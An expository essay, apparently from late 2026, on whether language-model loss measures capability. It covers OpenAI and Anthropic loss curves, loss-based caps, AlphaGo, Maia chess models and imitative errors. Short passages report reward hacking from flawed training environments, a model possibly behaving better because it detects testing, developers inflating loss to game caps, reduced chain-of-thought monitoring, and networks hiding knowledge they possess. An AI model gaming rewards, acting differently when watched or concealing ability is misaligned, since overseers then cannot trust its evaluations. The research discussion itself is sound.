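One explanation is that OpenAI had a backlog of pretraining improvements. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and started improving again with GPT-5.3. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied everything its researchers had learned since. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as the combined result of two years of research. If so, OpenAI could have made up for lost time with a few larger training runs. gw considers this the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out.

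Pachocki partly agrees. According to 苏, he attributes the faster fall mainly to long-running research and computing power, with AI automation contributing less so far. The longer-term average also makes a backlog plausible. The loss fell by about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. The pace in 2026 was just under four times that, which is still fast but well below seven times.

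The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but mentions some possible causes. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and the chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. For example, if a model's total loss on a file is 910 nats, its average loss per token is 0.910 over 1,000 tokens but 0.958 over 950. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, making the early part of the curve too flat. It would not explain the steep part, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again in 2026.

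Anthropic's curve provides a partial check, because it comes from different models and a different text. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, partly because it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. The values that 机器之心 lists from the chart give these rates:

| Period | Loss at start and end | Fall per year |
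|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | 0.313 to 0.279 | 0.018 |
| February 2025 to April 2026 | 0.279 to 0.250 | 0.025 |
| April to November 2026, ending with an internal model | 0.250 to 0.225 | 0.043 |

The last rate depends on an unreleased model. Anthropic's internal models reach low losses earlier than its released ones. One from August already had a loss of 0.238, almost as low as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Including internal models only at the end of the curve therefore makes the fall look steeper than it was, so Anthropic's data give only weak support to the idea that the whole industry suddenly got much better at pretraining.

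The third explanation is a real and lasting acceleration, with AI increasingly helping to improve the training of AI. Pachocki thinks this could bring a rapid series of advances in pretraining as early as 2027. If the backlog explains most of the fall instead, OpenAI's curve should flatten again once the company has worked through it. For now, the backlog looks like the better explanation for most of the change at OpenAI.

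### Equal losses and unequal abilities

If loss measured capability, test results should also have improved faster in 2026. Techkoll reports that two capability indices show no break in trend at that time. These are METR's index and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* describes how the best ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning to make better use of a chain of thought. OpenAI's own models accounted for the change, but its loss was almost flat at the time. Later, its loss fell much faster while ability kept to its old trend.

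Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote the post *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) in reply to Pachocki. It lists three drawbacks of loss, and the first is that loss misses what reinforcement learning adds. Developers measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so the loss these charts show for a reasoning model is the loss of its base model. The table shows some of the values 机器之心 reports from Kaplan's charts. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

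| Model | Test text | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's code | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | OpenAI's code | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | OpenAI's code | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI's code | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI's code | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic's code | 0.279 | 140.5 |
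| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic's code | 0.237 | 179.4 |

Each company measures loss on its own code (oaoage, *Anthropic の研究*, 2026) and in its own units (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026), so Anthropic's lower losses don't show that its models are better. Only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Units alone can make a large difference. A loss of 0.76 nats per token, for instance, is 0.19 nats per byte if the tokens average four bytes. The capability scores are somewhat more comparable, although Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones.

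GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on Anthropic's scale. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gain about 16.6 points a year on the ECI. If Anthropic's scale is similar, the difference between GPT-4o and o3 equals about sixteen months of progress.

GPT-4.5 is the hardest case to reconcile with treating loss as a measure of capability. It predicts OpenAI's code better than o3's base model, yet scores 12 points lower. When given a persona, it was also the most convincing machine in Jones and Bergen's trial. Its predictions and conversation therefore both closely resembled people's, but a model with a higher loss solved problems better.

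METR's researchers have suggested why models with the same loss can differ so much. Log loss scores a model on one token at a time, but the ECI and METR's index let it write any number of tokens before it answers. A model that can't produce 408 immediately after "17 × 24 =" may still be able to write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68 and that the sum is 408. Each step is easy to predict once the previous ones are written. A developer can therefore raise benchmark scores by teaching a model to use such steps well, without improving the base model. METR thinks the share of OpenAI's progress that came from better base models, rather than better use of steps, has varied over time. This could explain why the scores rose steadily in 2026 while the loss suddenly dropped. Techkoll notes that METR published this as a hypothesis, with less review than its full reports get.

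### Ivanov's nineteen models

Kaplan chose his examples to show that loss can mislead, so they don't show how often it does. Ivanov examined the question more systematically, using 19 open reasoning models that came out between January 2025 and July 2026. They range from 8 billion parameters to about a trillion. He measured how well each base model predicted web pages, code and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted the losses for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a linear equation:

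ECI score = a + b × base model's loss + c × release date

Loss and release date together explain 90% of the variance in the scores. At a fixed loss, the score still rises by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The 52% in Ivanov's title is the ratio of 6.9 to 13.3.

The 90% figure is compatible with Kaplan's examples, although it makes loss look more informative than they do. The equation also includes release date, which accounts for part of the fit. An 8-billion-parameter model predicts text much worse than a trillion-parameter model and also does much worse on benchmarks, so their losses differ clearly. The most advanced models from one company are much closer together, so differences in post-training have more influence on which does better. The sample of 19 models is also small. Ivanov found that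 restricting the analysis to one developer's models could change the 52% figure noticeably, though 52% stayed within the error bars of every such variation.

Another of Ord's criticisms is that developers now train their models on more code, so a test on code might exaggerate how much better recent models predict text in general. In Ivanov's sample, losses on code, web pages and miscellaneous text correlated strongly, and his main result barely depended on which he used. This makes Ord's concern less pressing, but it doesn't rule out that OpenAI in particular shifted heavily towards code in 2026.

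### Whose text the models are matching

Log loss on a company's code measures something different from log loss on ordinary writing. People leave mistakes in their letters and web comments, and a model has to predict those mistakes to get a low loss. Programmers usually run their code, fix what doesn't work and have a colleague review it before adding it to the codebase, so many of the mistakes are gone before a model is tested on it. If a codebase contained the answer to 17 × 24, it would be 408 far more often than nine times in ten, so a model that gave 408 a probability of 0.99 would have a lower loss than one that gave it 0.9.

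Reviewed code contains fewer of people's errors than most human text, so a low loss on it is better evidence of capability and worse evidence of human-likeness. Pachocki's correlation between loss and ability may be partly due to this choice of text. It may be weaker on diaries or film scripts, which often have no right answer to predict.

People may not have written all the code in the test set. OpenAI's researchers work with coding agents, which can write and change programs on their own, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses lines of code changed as one measure of how much these agents speed up research. It is unclear how much of the test set agents wrote. The set is a fixed snapshot, so the answer depends largely on when OpenAI took it. A snapshot from 2022 would be almost entirely human work, but one from 2026 could contain a lot of code by earlier OpenAI models.

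The difference matters because a model may predict text from related models more easily than text from people. Suppose that agents wrote half of the tokens in a test set, and that a new model was trained on a lot of similar agent-written code. If its loss falls by 0.10 on the agents' half and doesn't change on the human half, the measured loss falls by 0.05. That is almost twice the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, even though the new model predicts human text no better than before. It may have learned to program better, or it may only have learned that earlier models often wrote long comments and used certain variable names.

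All 13 models were tested on the same snapshot, so a rising share of agent-written code in OpenAI's codebase can't by itself have changed the curve's shape. A rising share in the training data could have, if the snapshot also contains such code. OpenAI could find out by measuring and publishing separate losses for code written by people and code written by agents. Until it does, its curve shows how well models predict one company's codebase, and it is doubtful whether that codebase should be called human text.

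### Forecasting ability and defining it

Kaplan doesn't dispute that loss is useful inside a company. Developers can use it, for example, to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Within one model family, the test text and units stay the same and post-training is often similar, which removes most of what could distort a comparison.

机器之心 gives both a loss and a capability score for seven recent Anthropic models, from Fable 5 in June 2026 to the internal model from November. In 20 of the 21 pairs, the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the other pair, the internal model from August had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but a lower score (175.8 against 177.4). The August model also scored 3.6 points less than Fable 5.2 with nearly the same loss, perhaps because Fable 5.2 had better post-training. Loss predicts capability less well than 20 out of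 21 suggests, since the later models mostly had newer post-training as well as lower losses.

A forecast can be right most of the time and still be useful. A definition has to be right every time, and Ivanov has a simple counterexample to defining capability as low loss. He imagines a model that never writes the letter Z. If it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss is infinite as soon as the test text includes one. Yet the model could be as capable as you like. It could prove theorems and diagnose diseases, and would only have to find another word for "zero". (Programming would be more awkward, because code is full of names like "size".)

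A real network gives every token some probability, so the effect would be finite, but it could still be large. Suppose one token in 500 contains a Z and the model gives each of these a probability of about two billionths. The loss on each such token is 20 nats, which adds about 0.04 nats to the average loss. On OpenAI's scale, that would more than cancel the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, even though the only change to the model is that it almost never writes the letter Z.

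### Limits based on loss

The distinction between a forecast and a definition matters in practice because Pachocki wants to use loss to slow AI development. He proposes that companies agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they reach a particular safety milestone. One milestone could be a better way to monitor models' chains of thought. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supports the idea. 苏 reports that some critics suspected OpenAI of trying to gain time for itself and thought it too secretive to be proposing shared rules.

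The limits could soon matter. OpenAI's unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. At the 2026 pace, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. At the earlier pace, reaching 0.70 would take about a year and a half, and reaching 0.68 would take well over two years.

Reinforcement learning would continue under a cap on loss. A cap between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Ivanov estimates from his 19 models that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, with an interval from 35% to 75% of the original speed. He isn't sure that this applies to the leading companies, especially if a cap led them to put all their effort into post-training. He adds that halving the speed might still be worthwhile.

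Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it needs to be. They normally adjust the weights in smaller and smaller steps towards the end of training, which lowers the loss a little further. 机器之心 lists changes to this schedule among Kaplan's examples, along with extra training objectives and test data in an unfamiliar format. Such changes could raise the loss without weakening the model that comes out of reinforcement learning. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer would give up almost nothing, whereas to lower its benchmark scores it would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

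Kaplan's third drawback is that a cap could push companies towards a more dangerous kind of training. They might take a smaller base model and apply much more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can train a model to get high scores in ways nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments, and Kaplan links flawed ones to some recent incidents. He also compares four Claude models that went through post-training together. Their scores for misaligned behaviour in automated audits, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the largest, Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be the only reason it behaved better.

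Falling loss also carries a risk, because it lets models do more without a chain of thought, which leaves less written reasoning for people to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects monitoring models to improve as well. He thinks it would be riskier to limit only pretraining and leave reinforcement learning unrestricted. Neither company has much evidence on how these two risks compare.

Loss still has an advantage over training compute as a measure of capability. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set their thresholds at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, has disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. Better algorithms had made up the difference. 10²⁶ FLOP is also far below the Direct Approach's estimates of the compute needed to train a model to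 write scientific papers indistinguishable from human ones.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model, including its overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Independent evaluators working inside the companies would test internal models before release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also suggested waiting some days after finishing a new model before using it for AI research, which would give the evaluators time to test for what the loss doesn't measure.

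## Chess and Go: predicting human moves and playing well

Resemblance and ability are much easier to compare in board games than in language. A program's resemblance to people can be measured by its move-matching accuracy, which is how often its first choice is the move a person played in the same position. Its ability is its rating, which depends only on the results of its games. On the Elo scale, which is standard for chess and Go programs, a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about 75% of the time. Move-matching accuracy is cruder than log loss because it counts only first guesses. Both measures have a limit, since people in the same position don't all play the same move, and nobody knows what that limit is.

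### AlphaGo's model of human play

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory. A position offers about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can check every continuation. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo dealt with this. DeepMind first trained a network on 30 million positions from games people had played on an internet server. The network gave each legal move a probability, much as a language model does with tokens, and training raised the probability of the move the person had chosen. On new positions, its first choice was the human move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best network from other research groups.

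At this stage, small gains in accuracy at imitating human moves brought large gains in playing strength. The researchers then trained a copy of the network by reinforcement learning. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. It won more than 80% of its games against the original network.

AlphaGo also looked ahead. Its search simulated many continuations, and at each step followed the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One was an estimate of how well the move had turned out so far. The other was a bonus proportional to

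P / (1 + N)

where P is the probability from the network and N is the number of times the search has already tried the move. The bonus directs the search towards moves with a high P at first, and fades as the search collects its own evidence. The obvious choice for P was the stronger network, but AlphaGo played better when P came from the imitator. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

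### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, four games to one. Its move 37 in the second game astonished commentators. According to Google, the chance of a human playing it was 1 in 10,000. Google Arts & Culture quotes Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, as saying "no experienced human player would ever have played it".

A program that always took the imitator's most likely move would never have played move 37 either. AlphaGo's search could reach it because a move's bonus shrinks as the search tries it more often. If a move has a P of 0.3 and the search has tried it 2,999 times, its bonus is proportional to 0.3/3,000, or 0.0001, the same as for an untried move with a P of 0.0001. The search will then start to look at the unlikely move, but will keep returning to it only if the results are good. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*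 points out that move 37 must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low probability.

A low probability from a model of human play shows that few people would choose a move, which may still be brilliant or terrible. The figure of 1 in 10,000 doesn't mean that the move was beyond people, since Google gives the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee Sedol played and which won him his only victory. The figure can't be checked directly, because no such position has come up 10,000 times.

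### AlphaGo Zero and the network trained on human games

The next version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it the rules and a network with random weights. For each turn, the network assigned probabilities to the possible moves, and a search improved them by simulating 1,600 continuations. Training then moved the network's probabilities towards the search's, and its forecast of the result towards the actual winner. The improved network made later searches better, and this cycle continued for 4.9 million games.

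AlphaGo Zero learned its move probabilities by minimising cross-entropy, the same loss used to train language models. It therefore also learned by matching a distribution, but the distribution came from its own search instead of from people.

To see what difference this made, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human games. They tested both networks, and a larger self-play network trained for 40 days, on games between professionals.

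| | Human games | Self-play, 3 days | Self-play, 40 days, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Squared error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |
| Playing strength, with search | weaker than self-play after 24 hours | beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 | Elo 5,185 |

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, was rated 3,739 on the same scale. The program trained on human games was probably weaker than AlphaGo Lee, since the self-play program overtook it in less than 24 hours but took 36 hours to overtake AlphaGo Lee.

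So the network that better predicted professionals' moves was a much weaker player. It was also worse at predicting who would win professional games than the self-play networks, which had never seen a professional game. Training may explain part of that second difference, because the researchers gave game results very little weight in the human-trained network to stop it from memorising them. Still, predicting a professional's next move is evidently a different skill from judging how it will affect the game.

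The self-play program's first choice still matched the professional's move about half the time. Silver and colleagues also found that it rediscovered several standard corner sequences that people play, then came to choose previously unknown variations over them. Professionals are trying to win too, so a strong program will choose many of the same moves without having imitated anyone.

The paper warns that human data may limit how well systems trained on it can perform. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games, had a rating of 4,858 and lost to Zero by 89 games to 11. This is weak evidence that the human games held Master back, because it also used hand-designed inputs and a different way of evaluating positions. Master had already beaten top professionals 60–0 online, so starting from human games doesn't prevent a program from becoming much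 stronger than people.

### Maia's predictions of human chess moves

Chess programs had become better than any human player by about 2005, and people soon wanted weaker ones to play against. The usual way to weaken a program is to limit how many moves ahead it can search. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) tested whether programs limited like this play like weaker people. It used roughly 500,000 positions from each 100-point rating band between 1100 and 1900, taken from games on Lichess, a free chess website where the average rating is about 1525.

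They first tested 15 versions of Stockfish, the leading chess program, each with a different search limit, and these matched between 33% and 41% of human moves. Every version matched strong players more often than weak ones, and the strongest versions best predicted the moves of almost all players, including the weakest in the test. Limiting the search therefore makes Stockfish play worse, but not in the way weak human players do. Leela, an open program that learns by self-play as AlphaGo Zero did, matched up to 46% of human moves, but no version clearly matched one skill level better than the others.

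McIlroy-Young and his colleagues then trained a network like Leela's on human games instead of self-play. They called it Maia and trained nine versions, each on 12 million games between players in one rating band.

| Program | Highest accuracy | Rating band it predicted best |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela, strongest version | 46.0% | 1900 |
| Maia, trained on 1100 | 50.8% | 1200 |
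| Maia, trained on 1500 | 52.2% | 1700 |
| Maia, trained on 1900 | 52.9% | 1900 |

Each Maia model best predicted the moves of players near the skill level it was trained on. Maia also predicted blunders (moves that greatly reduce a player's chance of winning) better than Leela did, although every program predicted them less accurately than good moves. *Maia-2* (2024) explains that people try to avoid mistakes, so the mistakes they make are more random.

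Maia plays without search because even a small search lowered its accuracy at predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Search presumably finds replies that a hurried person overlooks. In Go, search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating from 3,055 to 5,185. Search can therefore make a program play much better while making it much worse at predicting human moves.

Maia-2 later replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as input. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared it with earlier programs on 884,049 positions. The original Maia matched 51.6% of the human moves, Maia-2 52.0%, a 2025 model called Allie 55.9% and Maia-3 57.1%. GPT-3.5, a general language model, matched 53.7%, more than Maia or Maia-2. *Matilda* (2026) describes Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor so far and mentions another system, Maia4All, that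 needs only about 20 of a player's games to predict their moves. Accuracy has risen by about five and a half points in six years. Nobody knows how many of the remaining 43% of moves are predictable.

Monroe and colleagues also used Maia-3's design in Leela, which gained more than 100 Elo points and beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They conclude that performance and compatibility with people need not be opposing goals. Their evidence supports this for a network's design, but Maia-3 and the new Leela are separate networks with different weights. Maia-3 plays like a person because it learned from people's games, whereas the new Leela learned from games that Leela had played against itself.

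### What a network knows when it imitates a weak player

When Maia-2 predicts a weak player's blunder, it may fail to detect the danger, or it may represent the danger and predict the blunder anyway. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, looked inside the network to find out which. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 chose a blunder at the lowest rating setting and the best move at higher ones. For each position, only the rating setting changed, while the network's weights stayed the same.

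They then trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes covered 172 chess concepts, such as whether a given piece is under threat. Average accuracy was about 96% and typically varied by only about half a percentage point between settings. Maia-2 therefore represented the threat about equally well whether or not its chosen move dealt with it.

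Jiao and colleagues next retrained only the network's last layer, which turns this internal activity into a choice of move. On new positions, Maia-2's rate of finding the best move at the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The retraining used correct answers, so some of the improvement could be new skill. But when they trained the layer only on internal activity from the highest setting, it kept most of the improvement at lower settings, which suggests that the necessary information was already there. They had chosen positions that Maia-2 could solve at a higher setting, so the result may not extend to positions it never solves.

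GPT-4.5 also had the same weights with and without its teenage persona, but Jones and Bergen could observe only its conversation. The chess experiment adds direct evidence that a system can imitate ignorance while keeping the relevant knowledge. Judging Maia-2 by its play at the lowest setting would greatly underestimate its ability.

### Outplaying everyone in the training data

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network that learns only from weak players can become a strong one. They trained three networks on Lichess games, the first only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The networks read games as text, one character at a time, and never saw a board or the rules. To measure the networks' strength, they had each one play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels.

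At a temperature close to zero, where a network nearly always picks the most likely continuation, the first two networks reached a rating of around 1500. The first was therefore rated about 450 points above the best player it had learned from, and by the Elo formula should win over 90% of games against that player. At ordinary temperatures, neither network had this advantage.

Zhang and colleagues proved that temperature has to matter. If a network matches its training data perfectly, sampling a move from it is like picking one of the players at random and asking for a move. The average quality of its moves is then the average of the players' quality, and an average can't be higher than the best player's. (The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to face every position. If players mostly faced the positions they were good at, a perfect match could beat them all.)

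Lowering the temperature makes a model that predicts human moves choose the most common move more often. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in a position, and 10% choose each of six bad moves. At a temperature of 1, a model that matches these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so the best move's share becomes 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or 73%. As the temperature approaches zero, that share approaches 100%, even though most players get the position wrong, because their errors are split among six moves.

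The vote should help most in positions where weak players often blunder in different ways. The researchers checked this with 100 games played by the network trained on players rated up to 1000. Lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that were Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. It also raised the estimated chance of winning by an average of about two percentage points per move, and much of this came from large gains in a few positions.

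### When players make the same mistakes

Voting fails when so many players make the same mistake that it wins the vote, as with a multiplication that most people get wrong. Players' errors can be somewhat correlated, as long as they vary enough for the best move to get the most votes.

The third network, which learned from players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays roughly like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player does not play like a 2000 player who makes random errors. Presumably, 2000 players have knowledge that nearly all 1500 players lack, so a vote among 1500 players cannot supply it. Consistent with this explanation, moves in common positions varied least in the third group's games.

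That measurement covers only positions that occurred more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middlegame. Three networks is also a very small sample. All three may have reached the limit of what a small network can learn without seeing the board, which would explain equally well why the first two stopped near 1500. The mathematics of voting is sound, but lack of variety is only one plausible reason the third network failed.

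Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia articles. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two more ways for an imitator to surpass its sources. It can draw on a different specialist for each question, if specialists mostly write about what they know, and it can combine knowledge from several of them to answer a question that none could answer alone. The paper does not cover the discovery of new skills. A vote among human players would never have chosen move 37, and Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model could find solutions no human expert could devise.

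### Silver and Sutton's case against relying on human data

David Silver, the lead author of both AlphaGo papers, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, apply the lesson of Go to AI in general in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They credit human data with making language models remarkably general, but expect superhuman ability to come mainly from experience. Agents would act in the world, observe the results and keep improving for as long as they operate. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, quotes their claim that in mathematics, coding and science the knowledge available from human data "is rapidly approaching a limit". In a talk reported by Physics World, Silver said that giving an AI the knowledge people already have doesn't answer the deepest question, which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

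*Experience Is More Than Reward* (2026) supports this direction but doesn't equate experience with reward. The distinction hardly matters in Go, because only winning counts. But a scientist can learn a great deal from a failed experiment that nobody has scored.

AlphaGo's training started with human games, and its search worked better with suggestions from the network that imitated human moves than from the stronger network. The AI systems that have since proved important theorems also learned to predict human text first and then learned from rewards. Silver and Sutton are probably right that imitation alone rarely leads to discoveries, since even the most successful vote can only choose among things that people already do. But the games give much less reason to give up human data as a starting point, because AlphaGo Zero succeeded without it under conditions that few other tasks meet.

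### Where language differs from board games

AlphaGo Zero had the complete rules of Go, so it could compute the exact position that any move would produce and score a finished game without human help. This let it play millions of games in three days. Computer programs and formal proofs come close to these conditions, because a machine can run programs and check proofs. An essay or a piece of legal advice has no final score, and people usually have to judge whether it succeeded.

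Learning from scratch is also much harder in language than in Go. Two players who place Go stones at random still finish the game, and one of them wins, so a program can learn from the result. A program that outputs random tokens will practically never produce a valid proof, so it gets practically no rewards to learn from. Training a model to imitate human text first makes it good enough that some of its attempts succeed.

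An unfamiliar move in Go works just as well as a familiar one, but words work only because other people use them the same way. Two programs that learned to communicate purely through self-play could easily develop an efficient code that no person could read. Being good at language therefore includes resembling people to some degree, as does being good at Diplomacy, a board game that players win partly by negotiating.

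In chess, developers can also use separate programs for the two aims. A tutor can use Maia to predict the mistake a pupil is about to make and Stockfish to find the right move. A chatbot usually has to do both with one set of weights, which encode people's mistakes as well as their knowledge. Its instructions and later training determine which of these appears in an answer.

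## Human errors that models copy

A model that predicts human text well has to predict people's mistakes too. Always choosing the model's most likely answer removes rare mistakes. But if most writers who mention a subject repeat the same false belief, a model lowers its log loss by learning to repeat it. The model will make these mistakes because it learned them from its training text, whereas Turing expected a machine to make mistakes deliberately to fool an interrogator.

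### Common misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) distinguished two reasons why a model might say something false. The first is that it has not learned a task well enough from its training text. When they asked GPT-3 for 1241 × 123, for example, it answered 14812, about a tenth of the right answer. A closer fit to the text should make such errors rarer. The second reason is that the false answer is itself likely in the training text. They called such answers imitative falsehoods and expected a closer fit to make them more common.

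Their test, also called TruthfulQA, has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. GPT-3 answered, for example, that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may give you arthritis. The researchers wrote questions that they thought some people would get wrong, tried them on the largest GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote another 380 without trying them on the model.

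The researchers judged the answers themselves, using reference answers backed by published sources. They counted an answer as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so answering "No comment" to all 817 questions would earn a perfect score for truthfulness. They therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

The best model, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions. The human score of 94% came from one person, who answered 250 of the questions with internet access. The gap was wider for answers that were both truthful and informative, at 21% for the model and 87% for the person.

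Larger models were generally less truthful. The table gives the results for four sizes of GPT-3 with the standard prompt.

| Parameters | Truthful | Informative | Truthful and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% |

The last column shows that the share of useful true answers didn't fall. The drop was in answers that were true but uninformative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest model replied that you smash a mirror, and the largest said you get seven years of bad luck. But vague answers can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't give vague answers.

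Lin and colleagues also checked whether the questions were simply confusing. When they changed one to three words in each question to make it ordinary trivia, larger models did better than smaller ones, as they do on most tests. On the original questions, truthfulness also declined with size in GPT-Neo/J, a model family the researchers had not used to select questions. Imitation is therefore the most likely cause of many of the false answers.

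A model can even copy beliefs that few people hold. Most people probably don't expect bad luck from a broken mirror, but people who write about broken mirrors often mention the bad luck. Matching human text means matching what people write, which can differ a lot from what they would say if asked for the truth.

The decline with size soon stopped holding for all models. A later version of the paper added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had post-trained with human ratings, and Gopher, whose training text DeepMind had filtered more heavily for quality. At the largest sizes, bigger versions of these models did better again, though only slowly. An Anthropic model also improved with size when its developers had trained a prompt asking for honesty into its weights, but declined without that training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues,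 2025) cites several studies in which post-training reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The 2021 result is therefore mainly evidence about base models trained on ordinary web text.

Researchers still use the multiple-choice version, as *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) does. The questions and answers have been public since 2021, so a model may score high today partly because it was trained on them.

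### Buggy code after buggy code

Models also copy errors from their prompts. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. They tested it on 158 short programming problems. Each prompt contained three solved problems followed by a new one. The three solutions were either all correct or all subtly wrong, with mistakes such as counting one item too few. Automatic tests then checked Codex's solution to the new problem.

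Codex wrote worse programs after the buggy examples than after good ones, and the gap grew with model size. Larger models still wrote more correct programs overall, as *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out, but they improved less after buggy code. On GitHub, buggy code is more likely to be followed by more buggy code, so a good predictor should use a bug as evidence about the programmer, like a mistake on the sheet of multiplications.

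Chen and colleagues used the result to separate inability from what they called misalignment. They count a model as capable of a task if a better prompt or a little extra training can make it do the task. A model is misaligned if it does something the user doesn't want, even though it can do what the user wants and can tell which of the two the user wants. Codex was clearly capable of writing better programs, because it did so after good examples. There is weaker evidence that it could tell when users wanted better programs. Instructing it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little, and the researchers assumed that some extra training would have taught it to tell the difference.

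Codex did worse with no examples in the prompt than with good ones. An ordinary test score can therefore underestimate what a model can do, much as Maia-2's play at its lowest setting understates its knowledge of chess.

Another possibility is that unusual input confused Codex. Chen and his colleagues thought this unlikely because GitHub contains plenty of bad code. But confusion can matter elsewhere. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes tests in which models had to finish half-written programs containing a likely bug. On one set of problems, the bugs reduced success rates from 41–55% to 0.5–3%. The models often wrote the same ending they would have written without the bug, or changed the ending but failed to work around the problem. Neither is what one would expect from a model imitating a careless programmer. In the Codex experiment,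 the bugs were in separate, finished programs that the model could have ignored, so imitation is a better explanation there.

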